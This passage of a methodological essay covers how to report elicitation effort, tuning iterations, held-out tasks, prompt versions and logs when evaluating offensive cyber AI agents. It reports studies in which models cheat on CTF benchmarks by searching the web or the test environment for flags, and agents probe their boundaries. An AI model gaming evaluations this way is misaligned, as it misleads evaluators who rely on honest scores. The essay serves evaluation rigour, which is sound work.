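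The engineer-hours spent on React&Plan are harder to count because Palisade had built and tuned it for its own earlier study on InterCode-CTF. A count that starts with the new competition would show almost no hours, while one that starts with the first line of code would include the same hours in every study that uses the scaffold. Palisade could have reported the hours from earlier work separately from the hours added since, and listed the tasks used in the earlier tuning. Readers need to know those tasks because tuning on one set doesn't always help on another. React&Plan had done very well on InterCode-CTF but came last among the AI entries in both competitions.

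AI coding tools can also make engineer-hours hard to compare across years. An engineer can now describe a tool to a coding agent and get a working version within minutes, so an hour of work in 2026 may produce far more scaffold than an hour in 2023. The need for custom scaffolds may be falling too. In research with human participants, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that the harder CTF challenges were very difficult for novices and technical users who had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. RAND now considers those challenges solvable by people with no cyber expertise who can install Claude Code.

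A study should count the time people spend instructing the coding agent and checking its work, and report the machine's share separately in tokens or dollars. Converting both to dollars allows a single total. METR (2026) measures both human and AI effort in dollars for its "expenditure horizon", the spending at which the two achieve the same progress on a task. But prices change quickly, so a study should also report hours and tokens, because dollar figures alone would soon be hard to interpret.

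### When software does the tuning

A team can also have software search for a better scaffold. Machine time then replaces most of the engineer-hours, so a study that reports only human work could make a heavily tuned agent look almost untuned.

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026) describes a scaffold called GCAI that was produced by such a search. In each round, a language model rewrites the scaffold with one of eight aims, such as saving tokens or improving the tool definitions. A program compiles the new version, runs it on training tasks from Cybench and calculates a score weighted 70% for the share of tasks solved, 15% for speed and 15% for using few steps. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

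The resulting scaffold has 1,344 lines of code, against roughly 300,000 to 600,000 in the other main scaffolds tested. It solved 10 of 33 Cybench challenges in a comparison that held the model fixed. Its short length is not evidence of low effort, because the search may have discarded many versions. The description of the search gives neither the number of rewrites nor their cost. The final run on the 33 challenges cost $1,279, so a search that tested ten versions on that scale would have cost over $12,000. GCAI also required human work. The team derived it from CAI, and somebody had to choose the eight aims and the scoring weights and produce the roughly 1,200 lines of code that run the search and its tests.

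*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* gives a much better account of machine effort. It examines how far an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100, a chip used to run AI models, at a cost of under $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge. The agent started at 58% on 36 InterCode-CTF test tasks, and the best method raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

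They tried two methods of improving the agent before running it on the test tasks. In one, they fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts at 54 separate tasks. In the other, the model rewrote the scaffold's control loop, and they tested each new version on the same 54 tasks.

| Method | Use of machine time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Collecting successful attempts | 1.68 |
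| | Training | 4.30 |
| | Final test | 1.12 |
| Rewriting the scaffold | Writing each version | 0.06 |
| | Testing each version | 2.00 |
| | Final test | 1.33 |

For n rewrites, the total cost in GPU-hours is:

`C = n × (0.06 + 2.00) + 1.33`

An eight-hour budget therefore allows three rewrites. Testing accounts for about 97% of the effort for each rewrite, so a study that reported only the tokens used to write new versions would omit almost all of the effort. For GCAI, a reader would also need to know the number of rewrites and the effort spent writing and testing each one.

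The headline gain, however, reflects both better prompts and many more chances to succeed. The most effective method was to revise the task prompt after each failed attempt and try the same task again, which the budget allowed up to 15 times, while the starting score of 58% is for single attempts. This method also uses its extra compute during the test, so only the fine-tuning and the scaffold rewrites count as elicitation effort. The researchers make a similar distinction between "adaptation-time" and "deployment-time" compute, which would be useful in other studies too.

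Their budget also covers only the chosen recipe. The researchers tried two ways of preparing the training data and kept the one that worked better, but the fine-tuning figure does not appear to include the rejected one. The instructions for rewriting the scaffold listed mistakes to avoid, which someone presumably compiled after earlier rewrites failed. An attacker who already had the recipe could repeat it for $36, but discovering it took additional machine time and an unknown number of engineer-hours.

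### Score against cumulative effort

A single total of hours or GPU-hours can't show whether more work would have helped. In its transcript study, the UK AI Security Institute points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much each extra unit of engineering effort adds. An effort curve, which plots the score against the effort spent so far, is more informative.

Suppose that two teams test the same model and both report 52% after 200 hours. Their scores along the way might look like this:

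| Engineer-hours so far | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 20% |
| 50 | 50% | 35% |
| 200 | 52% | 52% |

Between 50 and 200 hours, Team A gained about 0.01 percentage points per hour and Team B about 0.11. Team B's agent would probably improve with further work, so its 52% is more likely to understate what the model can do. Team A may be close to the limit of its own methods, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its ceiling, because the team may have run out of ideas. With a small benchmark, much of the change may also be chance. One task out of 40 is worth 2.5 points, more than Team A gained in its last 150 hours.

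To draw the curve without tuning on the test set, the team can tune the agent only on separate tasks, save a copy after, for example, 10, 50 and 200 hours, and run all the saved copies on the test set at the end. The extra test runs cost money but require no more engineering. For an automatic search, GPU-hours or dollars can replace engineer-hours on the horizontal axis. METR's expenditure horizon uses a similar graph, which plots performance against dollars spent on the task itself. The same format would suit spending on elicitation.

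An early study by METR (2024), published in March of that year, came close to producing an effort curve. METR wanted to estimate how much dangerous ability later improvements might add to a model. Its staff ran four versions of their own scaffold, which roughly followed a year of development, with the same GPT-4 model on 195 tasks they had not used in any agent development. The simplest version could only run commands and Python code, and it scored 30%. Later versions used OpenAI's format for calling tools and then added more tools, such as web browsing and file editing. The final version generated eight possible actions at each step, used a second model to choose the best, and scored 38%. METR could not rule out that the eight-point gain was due to chance.

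OpenAI's own training had a much larger effect. In METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 scored about 5%, and METR credits OpenAI's later training with a gain of 26 points. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent work. This fits the later success of off-the-shelf Claude Code in AI vs. Humans. The study is weak evidence about hacking, though, because only two of the 195 tasks were hacking challenges, and its models date from 2023.

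METR's study lacks only the effort axis. METR describes its work on the scaffolds as "nontrivial" and gives a time only for its attempt to improve the raw model's prompt, which took "a day or two". A reader therefore can't tell whether the eight points took 100 hours or 5,000. The final version also relied on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At a minute each, the ratings would add about 150 hours of human work, which a strict count of engineer-hours might leave out. Studies that use such ratings should report them alongside the engineer-hours.

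METR also admits that it concentrated on GPT-4 and mostly reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better and the gap between the two models might have been smaller. A study that compares models should therefore report the hours spent on each, because a single total would hide such an imbalance.

### Comparing hours between teams

Engineer-hours are an inexact measure because the value of an hour's work varies. One expert might find in an afternoon what a less experienced team misses in a month, and some work makes an agent worse. In METR's study, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, despite the work others had put into them.

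*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) tries to account for skill with the term "quality-weighted elicitation effort". It considers a rule that testers should put in more of this effort than an attacker would, but finds the rule probably too conservative and leaves the right amount open. The weights would also be hard to agree on, because an expert's hour might be worth two of a beginner's on one task and fifty on another.

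Coarse bands may be enough for most purposes. A study could report whether its team spent under 10 hours, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or more, and add a sentence each on the team's skill and starting point. Imperturbable and CAI would fall into different bands even if both hour counts were off by half. The bands are precise enough to show whether a score took a weekend or a year, but not for finer comparisons, such as whether one team was 20% more efficient than another.

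*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) already uses two bands. Its "low-elicitation" forecasts use results from one simple scaffold, and its "high-elicitation" forecasts add the best results on public leaderboards. On a software engineering benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The bands describe the scaffold, not the engineer-hours spent on it, but they show that even a rough division can separate very different results.

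Outside assessors of AI companies could also ask for engineer-hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety policies partly on whether they justify that their elicitation matches what attackers could do. Five of the 12 received 0% on that criterion. The criterion covers details such as the computing power used in fine-tuning but does not mention staff time.

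Teams will also have reasons to distort the hours they report. Researchers promoting a new agent may prefer a low figure, because it makes the agent look easy to build, while a company that wants to show its model is safe may prefer a high one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that independent reviewers examine a written account of the elicitation and transcripts of the runs. Reviewers could also compare the reported hours with the dates of changes to the code. This would probably reveal a team that reported 20 hours after months of steady work, but not one that reported 300 hours instead of 500.

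## Tuning iterations and the selection of results

A team can raise its reported score by testing many small changes to the prompt, which adds little to the engineer-hours. An engineer can change a sentence in a minute and leave the agent running overnight, so ten such changes add about ten minutes. If the team then reports the best of the ten scores, the published figure may be several points higher than the agent would normally get, even if none of the changes helped.

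Each of these changes is a tuning iteration, meaning one change to the agent or the test setup followed by a look at the results. An engineer who makes five changes and then runs the agent once has completed one iteration. A program that scores ten prompts in parallel has completed ten, because the team can choose among ten scores. Rerunning an unchanged agent is not a tuning iteration, but a team that keeps the better score from its reruns gets the same advantage, so it should count them too.

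### Why the best score is too high

The same agent gets different scores on different runs, partly because models choose their words with some randomness. Suppose that a benchmark has 40 tasks, as Cybench does, and that an agent solves each task with an independent probability of 0.4. Its score will average 0.40, with a standard error (the typical distance of one run from that average) of

`SE = √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 0.077`

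Now suppose that the team tries ten configurations, all equally good. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of k configurations will on average score

`expected best ≈ p + c_k × SE`

where p is the true success rate and c_k is the average of the largest of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws c_k is 1.54, so the best score will average 0.40 + 1.54 × 0.077, or about 0.52. The team would report 52% for an agent that really solves 40%.

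This example exaggerates the effect, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose instead that the agent always solves 12 of the tasks, never solves 20, and solves the other 8 half the time. The average is still 0.40, but only those 8 tasks can change the score from run to run. If p_i is the agent's chance of solving task i, and n is the number of tasks, the standard error is

`SE = √(Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)) / n`

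A task with a probability of 0 or 1 adds nothing to this sum. The standard error falls to 0.035, and the expected best of ten falls to about 0.45.

| Configurations tried | c_k | Expected best if every task has probability 0.4 | Expected best if only 8 tasks vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Each additional version a team tries adds less inflation than the one before, so a rough count is enough. Readers need to know whether a team tried 3 versions or 300, but the difference between 45 and 50 hardly matters. In the second case, the score also cannot exceed 0.50, because the agent never solves the 20 hardest tasks.

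Real hacking benchmarks are probably closer to the second case, but readers can't tell how close unless the team runs each task several times and reports the success rates. With those rates and the number of iterations, readers can roughly correct for luck. If a team starts at 0.40 and reports 0.60 after ten iterations, luck would explain about 0.12 of the 0.20 gain even in the noisier case, and the rest is probably real. The correction is too large when some versions really were better than others, because the best version's score then depends less on luck.

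Choosing the best run differs from reporting pass@k, although both use repeated attempts. With pass@10, the team takes the best of ten attempts at each task and tells readers so. In the second case, pass@10 would be almost 0.50, and readers would not mistake it for a score from single attempts.

The team can easily remove run-to-run luck by running the winning version again and reporting the new score, which in both cases would average 0.40. But a configuration can also suit these particular tasks by accident. A hint about an unusual file format might let the agent reliably solve two of the 40 tasks but be useless on any others. That version would keep its five-point advantage however often the team reran it, and only testing on new tasks would show that the advantage doesn't generalise.

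### The expected best score for a given number of trials

Researchers who train machine learning models have the same problem with hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that they fix before training. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores highest on validation data, which serves the same purpose as an agent's tuning set. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that they also report how good a validation score one could expect from the best of one trial, two trials and so on, up to the number they ran. The calculation uses only the scores they already have:

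`E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n)`

V is the score of one random trial, and the sum runs over every score v the team observed. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The best of n trials scores at most v only when all n trials do, and the probability of that is P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n trials score below v gives the probability that the best score is exactly v.

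Suppose five trials scored 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. If we draw two of them at random with replacement (n = 2), the probabilities that each score is the best are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, so the expected best score is 0.44.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this formula gives values that are too low on average, because it treats the trials as if the same one could be drawn twice. They instead average the best score over every possible set of n different trials. The five trials above form ten pairs, and the higher score in each pair averages 0.45.

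| Number of trials (n) | Dodge and colleagues' formula | Tang and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.479 | 0.500 |

The differences look small, but in one simulation by Tang and colleagues they were enough to rank two models in the wrong order. They also tested the usual method of calculating error margins, which is to resample the observed trials. With 20 trials, margins that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) has since provided margins that contain the true value as often as stated.

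The number of tuning trials can determine which method performs best. On a sentiment classification test, Dodge and colleagues found that a simple statistical method did better with fewer than ten trials and a neural network did better with more. They also estimated that matching the published score of one question-answering model, whose developers had not said how they tuned it, would take 55 random trials and 18 days of GPU time. Such omissions were common. Of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials.

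Dodge and colleagues also give a rule for comparing results from unequal tuning budgets, which applies to agents. If the method with less tuning wins, more tuning would not change the conclusion, but if the method with more tuning wins, the method, the tuning or both may be responsible. If a new hacking agent had 200 tuning iterations and the old one had five, a win by the new agent is therefore weak evidence for its design.

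The formula is harder to apply to agents because it assumes independent trials, as when a program picks settings at random. Engineers usually read the transcripts from one version before they write the next, so their twelfth iteration depends on the first eleven. Dodge and colleagues call this manual search the least reproducible, since different people make different decisions. The formula would suit a random search over step limits or memory sizes. For manual tuning, a team could draw an effort curve that plots its best score so far against iterations instead of engineer-hours.

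Neither kind of curve proves that tuning worked, because ten equally good configurations would produce a curve that rises from 0.40 to 0.52 by chance.

### Prompts chosen with extra examples

Choosing a prompt can also bring a real and lasting gain that comes more from the team's data than from the model. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examined claims that models could learn a task from a handful of examples. Earlier researchers had often used many additional examples to choose the prompt.

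One study tested nine language models on factual questions about 41 kinds of relation, such as where a person was born, with up to 16 prompts for each relation. When only five examples were used to choose a prompt, accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than with the prompt that did best on a larger set of held-out examples. Choosing with five examples was only slightly better than choosing at random, and it closed 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. A smaller model whose prompt was chosen on held-out examples often beat a larger model whose prompt was not.

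A prompt chosen this way may do just as well on new questions, so a separate test set would not reveal how much the extra examples had helped. In hacking studies, CTF challenges with known flags can help in the same way. A team that tunes on 200 such challenges has more examples to learn from than a team that tunes on ten, even if both stop after 20 iterations. A study should therefore report the size of its tuning set as well as the number of iterations. A large tuning set doesn't make a score unrealistic, because attackers can download old CTF challenges too. They may find it harder to collect practice targets that resemble a particular company's network.

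Perez and colleagues were also sceptical of papers that claimed to have used no validation data, because the methods were so sophisticated that someone had probably checked results while designing them. Readers can reasonably have the same doubt about a study that describes an elaborate hacking scaffold but doesn't mention a tuning set, because its engineers may well have tuned the scaffold on the tasks they report.

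### Reproducibility checklists

Machine learning conferences have used checklists to collect this kind of information. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading conference, required with every submission in 2019. Several of the checklist's items could be used for studies of offensive agents with little change.

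| Item in the 2019 checklist | Equivalent for an offensive agent |
|---|---|
| How the authors divided their data into training, validation and test sets | Which tasks the team used for exploring, tuning and testing |
| The range of hyperparameters considered, how the authors chose among them, and the final values | The prompts, tools, memory limits and step limits the team tried, its rule for choosing, and the final version |
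| The exact number of evaluation runs | Attempts per task, and complete runs on the test set |
| Error bars, averages and variation | How much the score changes when the same agent runs again |

The second item is the hardest to adapt because a prompt, unlike a learning rate, has no range that authors can state in a few characters. The team has to list the versions it tried.

Later checklists added useful items. The second version of the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* covers the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* for ACL, a language-processing conference, included the validation score behind each reported test score. For an agent, the equivalent would be the tuning-set score, and readers could subtract the test score from it to see roughly how much of the tuning gain failed to carry over.

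NeurIPS still requires a checklist in 2026 and rejects papers without one. Authors have to say whether they specify their data splits and hyperparameters, including how they chose them, and whether they report error bars. Under the guidelines on computing resources, they should also disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed or preliminary runs. The checklist has no item on the number of tuning trials. A team could comply fully without reporting that it tried 300 versions of an agent, if it explained that it chose the best one on a tuning set and mentioned that preliminary runs used extra computing power.

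It is also unclear how much checklists help. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the 2019 programme improved papers, and only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Authors marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. Some of the other reviewers may have missed the code, but a checklist answer is still weaker evidence than the record it describes.

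*ReproEvalCard* (2026) audited 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems built around language models and found that 75% lacked randomness controls. Without information about randomness, readers can't easily judge how much a score would change on a second run, which they need to know to estimate selection inflation.

### Separate tasks for exploring, tuning and testing

The usual protection against selection inflation is to choose the agent on some tasks and report its score on others. In a three-way split, the team first watches the agent attempt a few exploratory tasks and reads the transcripts by hand. It then compares versions on a tuning set, chooses one, and runs it on a test set the team hasn't looked at before. In the earlier example, 0.52 would be the chosen version's score on the tuning set, and its score on equally difficult test tasks would average 0.40.

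Holding out test tasks from a small CTF benchmark makes the results less precise. If a team with 40 tasks followed the International Network's rule of thumb (two to five tasks for exploring, then 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for testing), it would have about ten test tasks, each worth ten percentage points. If an agent had a 0.4 probability of success on every task, the standard error would be 0.155, twice as large as with all 40 tasks. Two agents with true success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 would tie or finish in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Ten tasks also can't cover the field well and might include only one forensics challenge.

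The team could reserve more tasks for testing, but then it would have fewer to tune on and would be more likely to overfit the agent to them. Repeating each test task reduces the effect of chance differences between runs but doesn't make the ten tasks more representative. The team could also tune on one benchmark and test on another, although the gains don't always transfer, as with Palisade's React&Plan.

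An automatic search could tune on one half of the benchmark and test on the other, then start again with the halves swapped, so that every task is used for testing. Human engineers can't really start again, because they remember the tasks they tuned on first.

A test set is also no longer held out once the team uses its results to improve the agent. If an engineer sees a disappointing test score, fixes the parser and runs the test again, the second score partly reflects tuning on the test set. The team should report how many times it ran the agent on the test set and what it changed between runs.

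Researchers' prior knowledge of test tasks can influence an agent's design even when the test set is properly separated. Many CTF challenges are public, and so are write-ups of their solutions. An engineer who has read about a benchmark's cryptography tasks may install a suitable mathematics package before the first recorded iteration. The log would then show no tuning on the test tasks, even though the engineer's knowledge of them had shaped the agent. Dodge and colleagues similarly point out that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience has helped people narrow a hyperparameter search.

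A team can say which benchmarks its engineers knew beforehand, but readers can't tell from that how many percentage points this knowledge added to the score. It is better to test on challenges that nobody on the team has seen. Someone outside the team could withhold the tasks until the agent is final, or the team could use challenges written after that date. The solutions to these new challenges also can't have been in the model's training data.

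### What a team can promise in advance

Readers still have to trust that the team ran the test set as often as it says and reported the result it had planned to report. Preregistration makes this easier to check. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations, covering goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. After the third phase, the evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. They can make the plan public or share it only with selected reviewers. In the final report, they document and explain every departure from the plan.

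Researchers can preregister some kinds of work on AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, registered its methods and most of its main measures in advance and lists its deviations. Auditors of published papers can decide beforehand what to look for, but engineers tuning an agent have to respond to failures they didn't expect.

Carro and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that preregistration only makes exploration visible and doesn't forbid it. They concede that their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory analyses and to evaluations on very short timelines.

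A study of an offensive agent usually has an exploratory part and a final test. The team can't list its prompt changes in advance, but it can commit to logging each one. Before tuning starts, it can also fix the test tasks, the scoring rule and the method for choosing the final version. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators of systems still in development specify in advance which tests will track progress and which they will save for the finished system. At least some of the exploratory work can also follow a plan, since the AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist already has researchers choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study.

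For example, a team with 90 tasks might register a plan to tune on 54 of them for at most 50 iterations, freeze the version with the highest tuning score, and run it once on the other 36 tasks with three attempts each. The team would also commit to publishing the result, whatever it is, with the full log. If it later needs 70 iterations, it can continue and explain why. Readers would know that the extra 20 were unplanned, and selection would still not have inflated the test score as long as the team had not looked at the test tasks.

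Registration can't prove that the team hadn't already run the test. With a public benchmark, the team could tune its agent on all 90 tasks for a month, register a plan and then pretend to begin. Carro and colleagues worry about this "post-registration", but argue that public plans discourage it because reviewers may ask for changes, which would be awkward for a team that had already finished. Having an outsider withhold the test tasks until the agent is final gives much stronger protection.

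Few evaluators seem to preregister. A funding proposal for a preregistration tool, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, reports that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked for preregistration information on 635 benchmarks and found none. The proposal's author has an interest in showing that the tool is needed, and some evaluators may have registered plans that the search missed.

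## Prompt versions and run logs

A count of tuning iterations shows how often a team changed its agent but not what it changed. Many of the changes are to the prompt, where engineers can most easily pass on their own knowledge of hacking. A prompt version is the complete, exact text the team gave the model at one point in the study. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task), the tool descriptions, any worked examples, the task text and any reminders the scaffold inserts during a run.

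### Identifying a version

Reminders that a scaffold sends during a run are easy to overlook. In the UK AI Security Institute's transcript study, the scaffold sent a message such as "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" whenever a model replied without calling a tool. These messages used up part of some models' token budgets and cluttered their context, which the institute thought might have lowered their scores. One model called the flag-submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to refuse the task, and the scaffold kept replying that the submission was incorrect. A reader given only the system prompt would learn little about what this model read.

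A team may not have written all of the prompt its agent receives. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider can each add instructions, so it can be hard to work out exactly what instructions an agent received. These instructions can also conflict. In one evaluation the paper cites, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

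A team should save the full text it sent to the model, after the scaffold has filled in details such as the task description. It can label the text with a hash, a short code computed from the text, which changes if even one character does. Besides the code commit and model version that the International Network asks for, the team should record the date of each run, because a provider may change the model's hidden instructions or safeguards without renaming it. If each run's log includes the hash of the prompt used, readers can link prompts to results. An entry might show that prompt version 14 was used on 3 June in runs 212 to 251, all on the tuning set.

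A hash is also useful when a team keeps its prompt secret. The UK AI Security Institute describes its 144-word system prompt but withholds the text because publishing it might affect the validity of future tests. Other teams may worry about helping attackers. If the institute published a hash, an auditor with access to the prompt could confirm that it was the one the institute had used, and outsiders still couldn't read it.

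### Four kinds of prompt content

Sorting a prompt's sentences into four kinds is more informative than measuring its length, which is a poor indicator of how much human knowledge it contains. A page of advice on working carefully may include nothing about hacking, while one short sentence can give away a solution.

| Kind | Invented example | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| General conduct | "Check a result before you rely on it." | Almost any task |
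| Tool instructions | "The debugger needs the full path to the file." | Any task with that tool |
| Methods for a class of challenge | "In forensics tasks, look for deleted files first." | Other tasks of that class |
| Hints for a particular task | "The file you need is on the second partition." | That task only |

A sentence's row in the table depends on whether it would help on tasks its writer has never seen. If it would help on a completely different type of task, it is general conduct. If it would help only when the agent has a certain tool, or only on one class of challenge, it belongs in the second or third row. If it would help on no unseen task, it is a hint.

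Prompt instructions about general conduct leave the model to supply the hacking knowledge. Instructions that describe methods supply part of what the test is meant to measure, and a hint can supply most of it. METR's rule for missing knowledge doesn't draw this distinction. It depends on whether adding the same text to every prompt would solve the problem, so a team could paste a cryptography handbook into every prompt and still pass.

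Petrov and Volkov report three prompt changes for Imperturbable, the 17-hour agent. One makes the model inspect each task first, which is clearly general conduct. Another discourages it from guessing flags. This also counts as general conduct, because it would help on almost any unseen CTF challenge and involves no hacking knowledge. But it is closer to test-taking advice, since it would be useless against a real network with no flag to guess.

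The third change, recommending easier tools, probably added tool instructions. But if the separate cryptography prompt recommended a particular solver, it also told the model which approach suits that class of challenge, and so partly supplied a method. We would need the exact text to know. Still, going by the builder's description, most of the tuning seems to have supplied working habits rather than hacking expertise. That makes the agent's 19 solved challenges better evidence about the model than if the prompt had explained how to attack each type of cipher.

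Other sentences are harder to classify. A list of installed packages looks like a tool instruction, even if someone chose the packages with the test tasks in mind. A worked solution to an old challenge is a method if the test contains other challenges of that class, and close to a hint if it contains a near copy. One of the UK AI Security Institute's sample task prompts opens with "Check your first step before you leap." This sounds like general conduct, but the institute's task prompts sometimes include light details about the challenge, so it might be a veiled clue. If the clue came with the benchmark, every team's agent received it, so it isn't evidence of any one team's elicitation.

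A team should therefore note who wrote each sentence and what kind it is. When a sentence fits two kinds, it seems safest to choose the one that supplies more knowledge.

### How much wording changes the score

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing only the prompt's formatting moved performance by up to 76 points on some tasks. But *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, traces much of this sensitivity to rigid scoring that marks correct answers wrong when the model phrases them differently. A flag has only one correct form, so this problem should affect hacking scores less.

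Recent models also seem fairly stable on exam-style questions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports tests of three models on science, general knowledge and mathematics, using prompts that differed in wording, detail and layout. With scores averaged over eight runs per prompt, the standard deviation between prompts ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points.

Agents may be more sensitive to prompt wording, because a model that misreads an instruction early can carry the mistake through its later actions, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out. There is little evidence on hacking. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests the stages of a simulated break-in separately, compared each prompt with one paraphrase. Some individual scores changed, but the main conclusions held. However, one paraphrase is a small sample, and testing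 the stages separately gives errors less opportunity to build up than a full run would.

*Read and Ignore* (2026), which studied agents without an assigned goal, found a stronger effect of wording on what agents chose to do. In a pilot of 80 runs, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning cut the number of turns one model spent probing its boundaries from around three per run to almost none. This measures behaviour rather than hacking success, but an agent that explores less may also find fewer flags.

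Adding an instruction is a bigger change than rewording one. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) told an existing CTF agent, D-CIPHER, not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information" about the challenge and to rely on its own reasoning. Across two models, its successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%). They conclude that much of the original score probably came from remembered solutions. But nearly everything a model knows about hacking is pre-trained knowledge, so the instruction may also have discouraged legitimate expertise. By a rough calculation that treats the successes as independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

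Worked examples may matter more. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) credits them with a 6.2% gain for one agent that solved 13.5% of a CTF benchmark. (The survey also gives the fall in *CTFusion* as 29 percentage points when it was 29% in relative terms, so its figures need some caution.)

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these hacking studies, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with internet access and three versions of the prompt. The first had no rule on cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution. The third threatened automatic failure and listed prohibited actions.

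| Prompt | Flags found | Flags found without cheating | Tasks with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard rule | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe rule | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

The severe rule lowered the usual score by five points but raised the score without cheating by eight. The increase presumably came from less cheating rather than better hacking, because under the first prompt, a task on which a model cheated counted as unsolved in that score even if the model could have solved it honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 found 19 flags under the first prompt, eight of them without cheating, and 20 under the standard rule, all without cheating.

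Each model attempted each task only once per prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that differences of up to four tasks for one model could be due to chance. They base this estimate on how often a result changed between prompts when no cheating occurred. Those changes include any real effect of the prompts, so the estimate probably overstates the role of chance. The averages across all models are more reliable.

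The standard rule concerns general conduct and supplies no hacking knowledge, yet it changed the clean score by ten points. Sorting a prompt's sentences by the knowledge they contain therefore doesn't show how much each one affects the score. The severe rule is harder to classify because it names files in the test environment that might hold the answer. Seven models searched that environment for answers under the severe rule but not under the first prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the rule redirected some cheating away from web searches, but naming the files may also have given some models the idea of searching there.

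### What logs add

Complete logs contain the final prompt and the versions that the team ran and discarded during tuning, with their results. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into the inputs (all instructions and settings), the execution (each response, tool call and result) and the outputs (the final answer and how the grader judged it). If a team keeps every log, readers can count how often it reran a task and see whether it reported the first result or the best.

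Logs also let readers check exclusions. Kouremetis and colleagues left out Grok 4.20's results under the standard rule because 18 of its 23 attempts ended within six messages. They give this reason in the paper, so readers can judge whether the exclusion was fair. Lee and colleagues' exclusions are less clear. They started with 210 tasks and kept 180. They dropped four that they had used during development and found faults in another 26, some of which they say they rebuilt. But the final count of 180 suggests that they left out all 26. A task-by-task list attached to the logs would show whether they did.

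Removing incomplete runs can affect a score. If an agent crashes more often on hard tasks, a team that discards the crashed runs will report a success rate that is too high.

Logs should also record human interventions. Lee and colleagues' system has a control panel that lets staff step in, and a log that marked each intervention would show which successes were fully autonomous. Logs can also reveal settings that had little effect. The UK AI Security Institute set all its reasoning models to "high" reasoning, but the logs showed that one developer's models hardly used the extra reasoning, so a table of settings alone would have been misleading.

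*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to search thousands of logs with language models, since few people will read that many by hand. The team includes staff from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They first record the context of the runs, which in their Cybench example includes ten runs per task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, unlimited flag submissions and a prompt that did not explicitly mention an evaluation.

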